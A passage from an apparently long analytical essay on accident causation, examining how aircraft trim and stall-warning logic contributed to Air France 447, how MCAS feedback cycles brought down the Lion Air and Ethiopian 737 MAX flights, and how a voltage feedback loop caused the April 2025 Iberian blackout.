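| 2:14:28 | Sea level | 16.2° | The recording ended, with the aircraft falling at 10,912 feet a minute. |

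The first pull produced a climb of up to 7,000 feet a minute. The engines could not sustain that climb at such a height, so the aircraft gained altitude by losing speed, about 50 knots in half a minute. The other copilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to go down. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but only enough to slow the climb.

The other copilot also tried to restore the flying pilot's speed display by switching it to a different source, but the original source was about to recover and the new one was still iced. The flying pilot's display therefore showed no correct speed until about 15 seconds into the continuous stall warning, although the left display had been correct since 2:10:36.

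### The trim

An airliner's tail carries a small horizontal wing, the stabilizer, with hinged elevators along its rear edge. The elevators make quick changes of pitch. If the aircraft needs a steady push up or down, the automatic trim slowly tilts the whole stabilizer to supply it. Starting at 2:10:51, the trim moved the stabilizer from 3 to 13 degrees nose-up in about a minute. The stabilizer stayed there until the end of the flight.

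The trim had not malfunctioned. When BEA fed the pilots' stick movements into a simulation of the flight-control computers, the simulated stabilizer moved as the real one had. The trim was responding to the flying pilot's own commands, unlike on the Boeing 737 MAX, where software acting on a false sensor reading drove the trim. Because the trim preserved the effect of those commands, the stabilizer was so far nose-up that centring the stick was not enough to end the stall. Recovery needed a firm, sustained push forward.

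The stick gave the pilot little sense of this. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot losing speed usually has to pull harder and harder to keep the nose up, and the effort is a warning. In the A330's alternate law, a centred stick commands roughly the lift of steady flight. If speed drops, the computers raise the angle of attack to make up the lost lift, without any extra effort from the pilot.

This is a balancing loop, and it normally holds the aircraft on its path. But a larger angle of attack also creates more drag, which reduces the speed further and requires an even larger angle. If the engines cannot make up the lost speed, the correction becomes part of a reinforcing loop. An A330 in this condition would eventually stall even if nobody touched the stick. BEA thought the missing feel could have contributed to the flying pilot's failure to recognize the approaching stall.

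The A330 had another control law, for abnormal attitudes, that switched off the automatic trim. But the computers had rejected all three sources of air data, so only the motion sensors could trigger that law, for instance by detecting a bank of more than 125 degrees. The aircraft never met those conditions. BEA's narrative of the flight includes no remark by either copilot about the trim, so it is unclear whether they noticed it.

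### The warning that stopped

The stall warning depended on airspeed in two ways, and false speeds interfered with both. The angle of attack that triggers the warning is smaller at high speed. When the iced probes made the aircraft seem slow, the threshold rose to about 10 degrees, well above the true angle. The warning therefore sounded for only about a second at 2:10:10 and for less than half a second at 2:10:13. The BEA calculated that it should have continued for another two seconds and then sounded again. The other copilot asked "What is that?", possibly about the warning, which he had heard only in fragments.

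To prevent false alarms, the computers ignored the angle-of-attack sensors when all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to give a valid measurement. At about 2:11:45 the angle of attack passed 40 degrees. Air was then striking the forward-facing speed probes from well below, which probably helped push the measured speeds under the limit. The stall warning stopped, although the stall was deeper than before.

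| Angle of attack | Measured speed | Stall warning |
|---|---|---|
| Normal for cruise | Above 60 knots | Silent |
| Above the warning threshold | Above 60 knots | Sounds |
| About 40 degrees | Below 60 knots on all three systems | Silent |

The stall warning could therefore be silent because the aircraft was safe or because it was in a very deep stall. If the pilot lowered the nose in the deep stall, the angle of attack decreased, the measured speed rose past 60 knots and the warning came back. If he raised the nose, the warning stopped. A pilot judging his actions by the warning would have learned that pushing the stick forward caused the stall and pulling it back cured it, when the reverse was true. As with the pressurizer level at Three Mile Island, the signal's usual meaning had reversed once the system was far outside its normal state.

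After 2:11:45 the stall warning restarted ten times, including once after the flying pilot had pushed the nose down. He pulled back twice as it sounded, at about 2:12:52 and 2:13:52. The BEA thought he was reacting to the warning. The recordings show when he pulled back but not why, and two instances are weak evidence that he had learned the wrong rule.

The reversal cannot explain how the stall began, because the warning had already sounded correctly for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it. The reversal probably misled the captain more than the copilots. He walked in seconds before the warning stopped, and they told him that they had lost control and did not understand why. The warning's stops and starts then made the situation harder for him to diagnose.

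### What the pilots may have thought

The recorders preserved the pilots' words and actions but not their beliefs. BEA found that the autopilot disconnection surprised them. It attributes the violence of the first pull on the stick partly to that shock and partly to inexperience of hand-flying at high altitude, which is plausible but which the data cannot prove. It is harder to say why the flying pilot then kept the nose up. He was busy controlling a roll, and the stick now controlled roll more directly. He may have been trying to regain the 300 feet that the altimeter falsely showed he had lost. He had also wanted, a few minutes earlier, to climb above the cloud.

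It is also unknown whether the copilots registered the stall warning. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before it, and research on alarms suggests that busy people can fail to notice a sound. But the pilot at the controls selected full thrust, part of the stall drill he had learned, just as the warning began. This suggests he heard it, even if he did not believe it.

The flying pilot may have believed that the aircraft was going too fast. A stalling wing shakes the aircraft, and pilots were trained to associate this shaking, called buffet, with both excessive speed and stalling. On the A330 it occurs only near a stall. The message screen also showed a maximum speed but no minimum. About 51 seconds into the stall warning, he said, "I have the impression we have speed," moved the engines to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. This is good evidence of what he believed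 by then, but weaker evidence of what he believed in the first seconds of the warning, when he chose full thrust, because a pilot worried about overspeed would have reduced it.

The flight director, a set of crossbars on the main display that show the pilot which way to steer, may have encouraged him to keep climbing. BEA established that the bars disappeared and reappeared several times without anyone switching them on, and that they came back in a different mode. Before the failure, they had guided the pilot to hold altitude. They returned with a target climb of 6,000 feet a minute and later 1,400. The first figure was close to the aircraft's actual rate of climb, so the system had apparently adopted the pilot's mistaken climb as its target. The bars indicated a climb during most of the continuous stall warning. BEA considered it likely that he tried to follow them, but nothing he said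 confirms it.

The aircraft detected two important facts that it did not show the pilots. The first was the angle of attack, which three sensors measured. A marker on the speed scale normally showed where the stall warning would begin, but it disappeared when the computers rejected the speeds. The second was that the airspeeds were inconsistent. The message screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, but not the cause. The BEA established that the displays lacked this information, but nobody can know whether better displays would have changed what the crew did.

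BEA also found that neither copilot had practised hand-flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. They had practised stalls in the simulator at about 10,000 feet, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. Their airspeed exercise had produced none of the messages that filled the screen on flight 447. An Airbus training manual described training in recovery from unusual attitudes as superfluous because of the aircraft's protections. BEA suggests that the flying pilot may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, though the other copilot had read out the change to alternate law.

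### Would basic flying have saved the aircraft?

The case against the crew is strong. According to BEA's simulation, if the pilot flying had not touched the stick after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft would have rolled slowly to the left, with little change in pitch or altitude. Even at 2:10:51, lowering the nose could have brought the aircraft back within its limits, and pilots learn that response in their first hours of training. Airbus's defence in court stressed the crew's erratic behaviour and poor decisions, AFP reported in *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026).

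Other crews had also failed to do what the designers expected. BEA examined 13 flights on which A330s or similar A340s had lost reliable airspeed in cruise, and found no sign that any crew had applied the unreliable airspeed procedure. The stall warning sounded on nine of these flights. In a wider set of 17 crew reports, many pilots had found the warning inconsistent with their situation. They had some reason to, because in alternate law turbulence can briefly trigger the warning without endangering the aircraft, as long as speed, pitch and thrust remain suitable.

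But all 13 aircraft stayed within their limits, and five crews deliberately descended after a stall warning. An earlier flight, by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003, is an even closer parallel. Ice blocked at least two of the A330's probes, and both pilots pulled back on their sticks when the autopilot disconnected, one of them as far as the stick would go. The nose rose to 13 degrees up. When the stall warning sounded, they pushed the nose down hard, and altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

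These comparisons excuse the missed procedure and the lack of response to the first fragments of warning, but they do much less to excuse holding the nose up through 54 seconds of continuous warning. BEA concluded more broadly that the design of the warning and pilots' stall training did not reliably produce the right response. That conclusion can hold even if some crews respond correctly, because an airline that flies thousands of times a year needs the right response nearly every time.

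On May 21, 2026, the Paris court of appeal convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter, reversing their 2023 acquittal (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). Both companies said they would appeal, AP reported in *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). In its list of the companies' faults, *Les fautes retenues* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026), the court criticized Airbus for not displaying a general message about the origin of the failure within seconds, not introducing a new stall-recovery procedure before the accident and underrating the danger of iced probes. It criticized Air France for inadequate training and for making too little of its own crews' reports of similar incidents.

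The criticism of the display is persuasive, because the crew had correctly noticed that the speeds were missing, and a clear message could have helped them while the aircraft was still healthy. The stall procedure probably mattered less, because pilots already had a drill that included lowering the nose, and no drill helps a crew who do not realize they are stalling. The court cited experts who thought the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet, but BEA thought it was "doubtless already too late" when the captain returned, at about that height.

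Airbus had classified a sudden loss of several airspeed readings as "major", a category below the "hazardous" rating that the court thought appropriate. The classification was based on the assumption that crews had a procedure and had trained to use it. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines reported 16 probable cases of blocked probes in cruise on A330s and A340s. Airbus kept the classification because its systems had worked as intended each time. The safe outcomes made it harder to see that crews were not using the procedure, and they were weak evidence that crews could cope without it. If one crew in 20 lost control after such a failure, there would still be about a 44 percent chance of 16 incidents without a crash.

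## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing, too, assumed that pilots would deal with a failure. On that assumption, it rated unwanted stabilizer movement by the 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) software as "major". On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about five minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights, a single false angle-of-attack reading set off MCAS repeatedly. The same thing had happened on the Lion Air aircraft the evening before its crash, but that crew landed safely.

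Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, reconstructed the first crash in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019). Ethiopia's accident investigation bureau, EAIB, covered the second in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022).

### What MCAS was for

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, in redesigned housings. In early tests, Boeing found that the new engines and housings tended to push the nose up further when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack. The company made some aerodynamic changes and added MCAS, an extension of the existing speed trim system, which automatically adjusts the stabilizer. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes this history in its September 2019 report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*.

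Boeing first designed MCAS for fairly high speeds, where it could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 the company extended MCAS to low speeds. The stabilizer has less effect at those speeds, so the new version could move it by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing's pilots tried the revised version in a simulator, and the company kept the "major" rating.

MCAS worked only when the autopilot was off and the flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for takeoff and landing, were fully retracted. It took the angle of attack from one of two sensors, small vanes on either side of the nose. If the reading rose above a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down. It moved the stabilizer back once the reading fell below the threshold, which made the system a balancing loop as long as the sensor was working.

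The left sensor on the Lion Air aircraft read about 21 degrees too high, so lowering the nose did not bring the reading down far enough. At one point on flight 610, the right sensor read −3 degrees while the left read 18.

### One cycle

Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but using the switches also reset it. If the angle-of-attack reading was still high five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A pilot who never touched the switches would have faced only one activation but would have had to hold the nose up by force.

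The recorders measured the stabilizer's position in trim units, each about one degree, with lower numbers meaning more nose-down. This is one cycle from Lion Air 610:

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Stabilizer afterwards (units) |
|---|---|---|
| About 23:25:35 | The captain released the trim switches | 6.19 |
| 23:25:40 | MCAS trimmed nose-down for six seconds | 4.67 |
| 23:25:46 | The captain trimmed nose-up for eight seconds in all | 6.27 |
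| 23:26:00 | MCAS began again | |

MCAS moved the stabilizer about 0.25 units a second, while the captain moved it about 0.2. A full MCAS movement of 2.5 units took nine or ten seconds, and undoing it at the captain's rate would take more than 12.

Each time the captain corrected a nose-down movement, he also started the timer for the next one. As long as he undid each movement completely, the aircraft stayed roughly level. If he stopped short, the next activation started from a position that was already nose-down, so the uncorrected parts added up even though the individual activations did not grow.

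### Two Lion Air flights

The false reading affected other systems besides MCAS, so one broken sensor looked to the pilots like several separate faults. The aircraft's computers use angle of attack to correct airspeed and altitude, so the captain's display showed both incorrectly. The reading also set off his stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and turned on a light indicating a fault in the system that gives the column its feel.

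The AOA DISAGREE alert, which compares the two angle-of-attack sensors, would have pointed to the cause, but KNKT found that it was not available on this aircraft. Boeing had intended it to be standard, but the software enabled it only for airlines that had bought an optional angle-of-attack gauge.

On October 28 an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left sensor because the captain's speed and altitude displays had been failing for several days. The replacement was a used part that a Florida company had repaired. The installation test did not reveal the sensor's 21-degree error. The engineer had not recorded the test values, and the test photographs he gave investigators showed a different aircraft.

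That evening's crew flew to Jakarta with the stick shaker active the whole way. They countered several MCAS movements with electric trim, then noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. When he reconnected it, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. Disconnecting and reconnecting the motor was a good test, because the trouble stopped and started with it. The crew also had some help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit.

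After landing, the crew reported the speed and altitude disagreements and the feel light. They did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. An engineer flushed the pressure-sensing equipment, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft at 2:30 a.m. The trim problem was in the flight recorder's data but not in the maintenance log, where the next crew could have seen it.

The stick shaker started again as flight 610 lifted off. A few minutes later an automatic voice warned of low airspeed while the captain's display showed 306 knots. The bands for "too slow" and "too fast" on his speed scale merged, so it showed no safe speed. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and later its speed.

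The captain inferred that the airspeed was unreliable, as it was on his own display, and called for the checklist. The first officer took more than a minute to find it. Meanwhile, when the flaps first retracted, MCAS trimmed nose-down for ten seconds. The captain called for the flaps again, which kept MCAS off for about two and a half minutes, but the crew did not recognize that this was a remedy. They retracted the flaps again, with no discussion on the voice recorder, and MCAS resumed.

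Over the next five minutes the captain countered 21 activations while the first officer read the airspeed checklist. The captain also asked for an engineer who was on board to come and look at the problem, and then asked the first officer to fly. KNKT's detailed history of the flight does not mention the trim at the handover. The captain may have been correcting it almost by habit, without identifying it as the problem.

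In the 47 seconds after 23:31:00, MCAS trimmed nose-down for about 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed nose-up for about ten, in short bursts. The stabilizer moved from 5.4 units to 0.3. The first officer pulled on the column with up to 93 pounds of force and told the captain that the aircraft was flying down. The captain, who was talking to air traffic control, replied that it was OK.

KNKT criticized both pilots, particularly the first officer, who was unfamiliar with procedures and had struggled with aircraft handling in training, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). These weaknesses probably help explain the last minute of the flight, but not why the captain, who could control the aircraft, never used the cutout switches.

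### What pilots could know about MCAS

Neither Lion Air crew knew how MCAS worked, because the flight manual and the training did not mention it. Democratic investigators on a House of Representatives committee later accused Boeing of concealing it from pilots. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republicans on the committee called the investigators' report partisan.

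Boeing expected pilots to treat unwanted MCAS movements as a runaway stabilizer, for which they already had a procedure. They were to hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and automatic throttle, set the cutout switches and trim by hand. But the symptoms did not closely match the name, because pilots expect a runaway stabilizer to keep moving. MCAS stopped whenever the captain trimmed and stayed off for five seconds afterward.

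The trim wheel in a 737 also turns by itself in ordinary flight. While the flaps were out on flight 610 and MCAS could not act, the recorder logged a series of automatic nose-down movements lasting a second or two, presumably from the speed trim system. A pilot glancing at the wheel had to tell harmful movements from routine ones. The earlier crew managed this without knowing that MCAS existed, but they needed several cycles.

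Nine days after the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, issued an emergency directive describing the repeated nose-down trim and the other effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. It required pilots to respond by moving the cutout switches to CUTOUT and leaving them there for the rest of the flight. Pilots could first use electric trim to relieve the forces on the column, but the directive did not require this.

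### Ethiopian 302

The Ethiopian captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. Just after liftoff, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the right. The sensor's manufacturer concluded that something had struck the vane, most likely a bird. EAIB listed electrical and flight-control faults from the previous months that a bird strike could not explain.

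The captain's stick shaker started, and an anti-ice caution lit up because the sensor's heater had failed. He tried three times to engage the autopilot. On the third try it stayed on for 32 seconds and lowered the nose to reach a falsely high minimum speed. The engines also stayed at takeoff thrust, because the two sides' speed data disagreed and the automatic throttle therefore never received the command to reduce power. The crew got no alert about this.

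MCAS first acted at 5:40:00 UTC, as soon as the flaps were retracted. In nine seconds it moved the stabilizer from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain was pulling with about 90 pounds of force but trimmed back for only two seconds. MCAS acted again, and this time he trimmed for nine seconds, which undid the second movement but not the first. A ground-proximity warning had just stopped when he released the switches, so he may have thought he had done enough.

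The first officer then suggested the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. About 38 seconds after the first MCAS activation, they had reached the step that the Lion Air 610 crew never found. When MCAS issued another command five seconds later, the stabilizer did not move. But it was stuck at 2.3 units, and the cutout had also disabled the electric trim that could have moved it back.

The pilots could then move the stabilizer only with the manual wheel, which becomes harder to turn as speed increases and as the pilots pull harder on the column. The first officer tried it at about 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed, and said, "It is not working." For two and a half minutes the pilots held the column with an average force of 94 pounds. Less than a minute before the crash, they reviewed the caution light and the captain said, "Left alpha vane", another name for the broken sensor,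 but by then knowing the cause did not help them move the stabilizer.

The crew then reconnected the electric trim, contrary to the directive, and the captain made two very short nose-up inputs. Nobody knows why they were so short. They hardly moved the stabilizer but did reset MCAS, which five seconds later trimmed the stabilizer nose-down to 1 unit, and the aircraft dived. Holding the trim switches in the nose-up position would have kept MCAS from acting and, at the rate measured on Lion Air 610, might have returned the stabilizer to 4.6 units in about 12 seconds.

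| | Lion Air, October 28 | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's knowledge of MCAS | None | None | FAA directive issued four months earlier |
| Main inference | Unreliable airspeed, then runaway trim | Unreliable airspeed and a "flight control problem" | "Flight control problem", then trim |
| Use of electric trim | Countered several activations | Countered more than 20, then fell behind | Left the first activation mostly uncorrected |
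| Cutout switches | Set, tested and set again | Never set | Set after 38 seconds, later reversed |

Knowing about MCAS was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for recovering the aircraft. The directive probably helped the Ethiopian crew find the right switches, but these only prevented the stabilizer from moving further. They were much less useful once the stabilizer was far out of position and the aircraft was flying very fast.

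### The pilots Boeing assumed

The NTSB report examined how Boeing had classified an unwanted MCAS activation as only a "major" hazard. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognize the stabilizer's movement, immediately trim away the extra force on the column and, if the movement continued, follow the runaway stabilizer procedure. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions.

Boeing had tested pilots' responses by moving the stabilizer in a simulator as MCAS would. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate a false angle-of-attack reading, so the stick shaker did not activate and the speed and altitude readings did not disagree. Real crews would have to recognize the stabilizer problem while dealing with these others.

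The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed on all three flights and did not match the assumptions on any of them, including the flight that landed safely. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would cope, but enough to cast serious doubt on an assumption about what trained pilots will do. The rating determined how much protection the design needed, and a more severe one would have made it much harder to justify relying on a single sensor.

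The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could produce before assuming that pilots will respond correctly, and that the FAA develop better ways to test such assumptions. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt stressed that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*.

### The dispute over the Ethiopian crew

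The EAIB's final report attributed the crash to MCAS alone. The bureau left out the American comments on its draft, so the NTSB took the unusual step of publishing them itself (NTSB, 2022). France's BEA, which had helped with the flight recorders, also objected. Neither agency disputed Boeing's responsibility, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

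BEA argued that the crew's errors before and after the first MCAS activation also contributed. The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot, although the stall and airspeed procedures both required him to leave it off. Neither pilot mentioned the speed and altitude disagreement messages, which they probably never saw. The captain used too little electric trim and did not reduce thrust. BEA thought the inexperienced first officer was overwhelmed, and regretted that EAIB had left out parts of the cockpit transcript that showed his difficulties.

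It also criticized the airline for telling pilots about MCAS through an electronic document system that could not show whether they had read or understood the information. This weakens any claim that the crew "knew" about MCAS, though the first officer suggested using the cutout switches, which indicates that he had learned at least part of the procedure.

The point about thrust is persuasive because an overspeed warning sounded for more than two minutes, both pilots remarked on the speed, and slowing down would have made the trim wheel easier to turn. BEA also noted that pilots in simulator sessions found it instinctive to use as much electric trim as they needed. That is weaker evidence, since those pilots were taking part in an investigation and knew roughly what to expect.

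The Ethiopian crew's errors before MCAS first activated explain less. They left the aircraft fast and the crew confused, but the October 28 crew flew all the way to Jakarta with a false stall warning. MCAS turned the Ethiopian crew's mistakes into a fatal crash. EAIB was right to put MCAS at the centre, but it should also have addressed the crew's actions, because they help show how the same failure could end so differently.

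### The redesign and the alert rules

Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, which means one false reading cannot start the loop. It now acts only once in response to an erroneous reading, so a pilot's correction no longer triggers it again. Boeing also limited its total movement so that pilots can always overcome it with the column. Boeing revised the manuals and training as well, and the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

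Alerts have changed more slowly. An FAA rule already required them to identify the problem and the right action, and to be understandable when several appear together. The NTSB also wanted systems to help pilots work out which action to take first. In December 2020 Congress barred the FAA, starting two years later, from certifying new airliner designs unless their alerting systems helped crews prioritize.

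Two other versions of the MAX, the 7 and the 10, were still awaiting certification when that deadline arrived, and Congress exempted them in December 2022. In return, it required Boeing to add a system that checks the readings from the two vanes against a third, calculated angle of attack, and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker. Within three years of the MAX 10's certification, airlines must fit both to the MAXs they already fly.

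## The Iberian blackout, April 2025

On April 28, 2025, a reinforcing feedback loop blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. Unlike MCAS, which one company designed and which ran inside a single aircraft, this loop was designed by nobody and ran through power plants with many owners. More than 50 million people lost power at 12:33 p.m. Restoring it took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. It was Europe's worst blackout in more than 20 years and the first there caused by excessive voltage.

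ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout, as European law requires. The panel published its 472-page final report on March 20, 2026, and summarized the findings in an ENTSO-E briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026). Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* covers the findings in more detail.

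### Voltage and reactive power

Voltage is roughly the electrical equivalent of pressure in a pipe. Spain's main transmission grid has a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). Too much voltage can damage equipment, so protective devices disconnect it automatically, which engineers call a trip.

Grids use alternating current, which swings back and forth 50 times a second in Europe. Most of the energy travels one way, from power plants to customers. This is active power, measured in megawatts (MW). Some energy only moves to and fro between the grid and equipment that briefly stores it in electric or magnetic fields. This is reactive power, measured in megavars. It does no useful work, but it strongly affects voltage. By convention, equipment that "produces" reactive power pushes the voltage up, and equipment that "absorbs" it, such as a motor with magnetic coils, pulls the voltage down.

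A shunt reactor is a large coil that operators connect to the grid to absorb reactive power, and it is either on or off. The rotating generators in nuclear, gas and hydroelectric plants can adjust their absorption continuously as the voltage changes. Solar and wind plants can often do this too, but Spanish rules at the time required them to keep reactive power in a fixed proportion to active power. A solar plant that absorbed 20 megavars while producing 100 MW would therefore absorb only 10 at 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. Almost all other grids with a lot of solar and wind power abandoned this practice 10 to 20 years ago, according to *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute. Two Spanish power companies paid for the review.

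Transmission lines both produce and absorb reactive power. In the lecture *Iberian blackout*, power-systems professor Bialek explains that a line produces an about constant amount, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. A line therefore lowers the voltage when heavily loaded and raises it when lightly loaded.

Suppose each line in a group produces 100 megavars whatever its load, and absorbs 100 megavars when it carries 500 MW. At a steady voltage, a line carrying *P* megawatts absorbs 100 × (*P*/500)² megavars.

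| Lines in use | Total power carried (MW) | Load per line (MW) | Reactive power produced (megavars) | Reactive power absorbed (megavars) | Surplus (megavars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,000 | 500 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 400 | 500 | 320 | 180 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 300 | 500 | 180 | 320 |

Connecting a fifth line creates a surplus of 180 megavars, and sending less power through the same five lines raises it to 320. Disconnecting a shunt reactor that had been absorbing 150 megavars would raise the surplus to 470. Unless other equipment absorbs it, the voltage rises.

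### Damping the oscillations

Generators across continental Europe turn in step, as if linked by springs. A disturbance can set groups of generators swinging against each other, so that power surges back and forth between regions. In a well-damped grid, these oscillations soon die away. When they don't, operators can connect more lines to strengthen the links between regions and reduce the power flowing between them.

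Two large oscillations crossed the Spanish grid in the half hour before the blackout. The first lasted from 12:03 to 12:08, with a swing about every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced it to power electronics in southern Spain, and Spain's grid operator placed the source at a plant in Badajoz province (Red Eléctrica, 2026). Maio's *Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* puts the largest voltage swing during this oscillation at 30 kV. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, generators in Spain and Portugal swung against those in eastern Europe about once every five seconds.

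The Spanish and French operators followed a protocol they had agreed in advance. They cut exports to France by 800 MW after the first oscillation and by 500 MW after the second. The Spanish operators also reconnected ten 400 kV lines, and because the voltage dipped during the oscillations, they disconnected some shunt reactors.

The oscillations stopped, but each of these steps also raised the voltage. Spain routinely takes lines out of service to keep its voltage down, so reconnecting them undid that precaution. Most conventional plants were already close to their minimum output, so solar and wind plants reduced theirs to cut exports. As they produced less active power, they also absorbed less reactive power.

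The operators knew in general that this would happen. Grid Strategies' *A review of reports on Spanish blackout causes and solutions* quotes Red Eléctrica's report, which acknowledges that the damping measures "tend to cause system voltages to rise" but gives damping priority. That priority was defensible, because a large oscillation can itself disconnect plants. In the last five to ten minutes before the blackout, the operators were reversing some of their reactor switching to lower the voltage, and by 12:32 it had settled below 420 kV. The hidden part of the interaction was how little further the voltage had to rise before generators began to trip.

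### Ninety seconds

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | The voltage began rising at many points. Large solar and wind plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and their absorption of reactive power fell with it. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation. |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lost 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of solar and wind power tripped in several provinces. |
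| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism, meaning that their generators no longer turned in step with the rest of Europe's. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected. |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnected, and the grid collapsed. |

High voltage tripped generators that had been absorbing reactive power. Without them, the voltage rose further and tripped more generators. According to *Incidente 28 abril 2025* (2025), by the grid operator Red Eléctrica, the trip near Granada removed 355 MW of generation that had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. The trips also reduced the power flowing out of the southwest, so the transmission lines absorbed less reactive power. The second group of generators tripped 19 seconds after the first trip, and the third about a second later. Including smaller losses, more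 than 2,500 MW of generation was lost in 78 seconds.

The first drop in output, at 12:32, may have had an ordinary commercial cause. According to EPRI, some solar and wind plants cut production quickly that morning when the market price fell below zero, and raised it again when the price recovered. In most countries, such swings mainly make it harder to match supply to demand, but under Spain's fixed-proportion rule they also changed the voltage.

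### The 435 kV limit

Spain allowed its 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV, while Portugal and most of Europe set the limit at 420 kV. EPRI understood the Spanish regulator to permit continuous operation at 435 kV, though Power Magazine describes it as a limit for transient conditions. Generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. Spain's upper limit therefore left a margin of either zero or 5 kV before plants could legally disconnect, compared with 15 or 20 kV under a 420 kV limit.

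In practice, many plants were set to tolerate slightly higher voltages. According to EPRI's (2025) slides for the Texas grid operator, solar and wind plants on the 400 kV grid were typically set to trip when voltage stayed at about 1.11 times nominal, or 444 kV, for one second. But the panel found that some plants were set to trip below the required level, and some tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass.

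The voltage on the 400 kV grid was also only an indirect measure of the voltage at the plants. Many solar and wind plants share a substation, where transformers step the voltage down from 400 kV to 220 kV and then lower. These transformers can adjust their ratio as the grid voltage changes, but they typically wait 10 to 60 seconds before doing so, to avoid needless wear. On April 28, the voltage on the 400 kV grid rose by more than 15 kV in 30 seconds in some places. The voltage on the 220 kV side could therefore become too high while the 400 kV side was still within its limits, and EPRI thinks this most likely explains the first trip.

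Europe's official scale for grid incidents was just as poorly suited to fast changes. It counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. The voltage in Spain exceeded 110 percent of nominal for 16 seconds, so it did not count as a violation even though Spain had a blackout. This detail comes from a passage of the final report reprinted by a legal blog in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

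### What the control room could see

The operators had plenty of evidence that the voltage was abnormal. It became more variable from about 9:00 a.m. and swung widely from 10:30. One swing of about 45 kV in five minutes tripped some large customers. Customers had also tripped six days earlier, on April 22, when the voltage in the southwest rose by about 20 kV in less than two minutes and passed 435 kV. pv magazine's *An uncomfortable truth* (2026) traces the warnings back to January 31, when abnormal voltage pushed a nuclear plant to one of its operating limits.

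The operators also knew that the south was short of generators that could control voltage. EPRI listened to recordings of calls in which they discussed the shortage with the local distribution company. Only ten conventional plants were controlling voltage across Spain, the fewest on any day that year, and few of them were in the south. Red Eléctrica had scheduled two for the southwest, but one dropped out the night before and nobody replaced it. In the recordings, the operators mention the merit order, the market ranking under which the cheapest plants run first, as an obstacle to getting more plants. The recordings don't show whether they thought they were allowed to override it.

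No public evidence suggests that anyone disbelieved a voltage reading. The difficulty was deciding what the readings meant. Spanish rules limited how high the voltage could go but not how fast it could change, so a rapidly swinging voltage could still count as normal. EPRI also raises the possibility of "normalization of deviance", in which people stop reacting to violations that have done no harm before. Operators at Three Mile Island had similarly stopped treating a hot drain pipe as a warning. EPRI's suggestion is plausible, but the public reports contain very little about what the operators had on their screens or what they thought.

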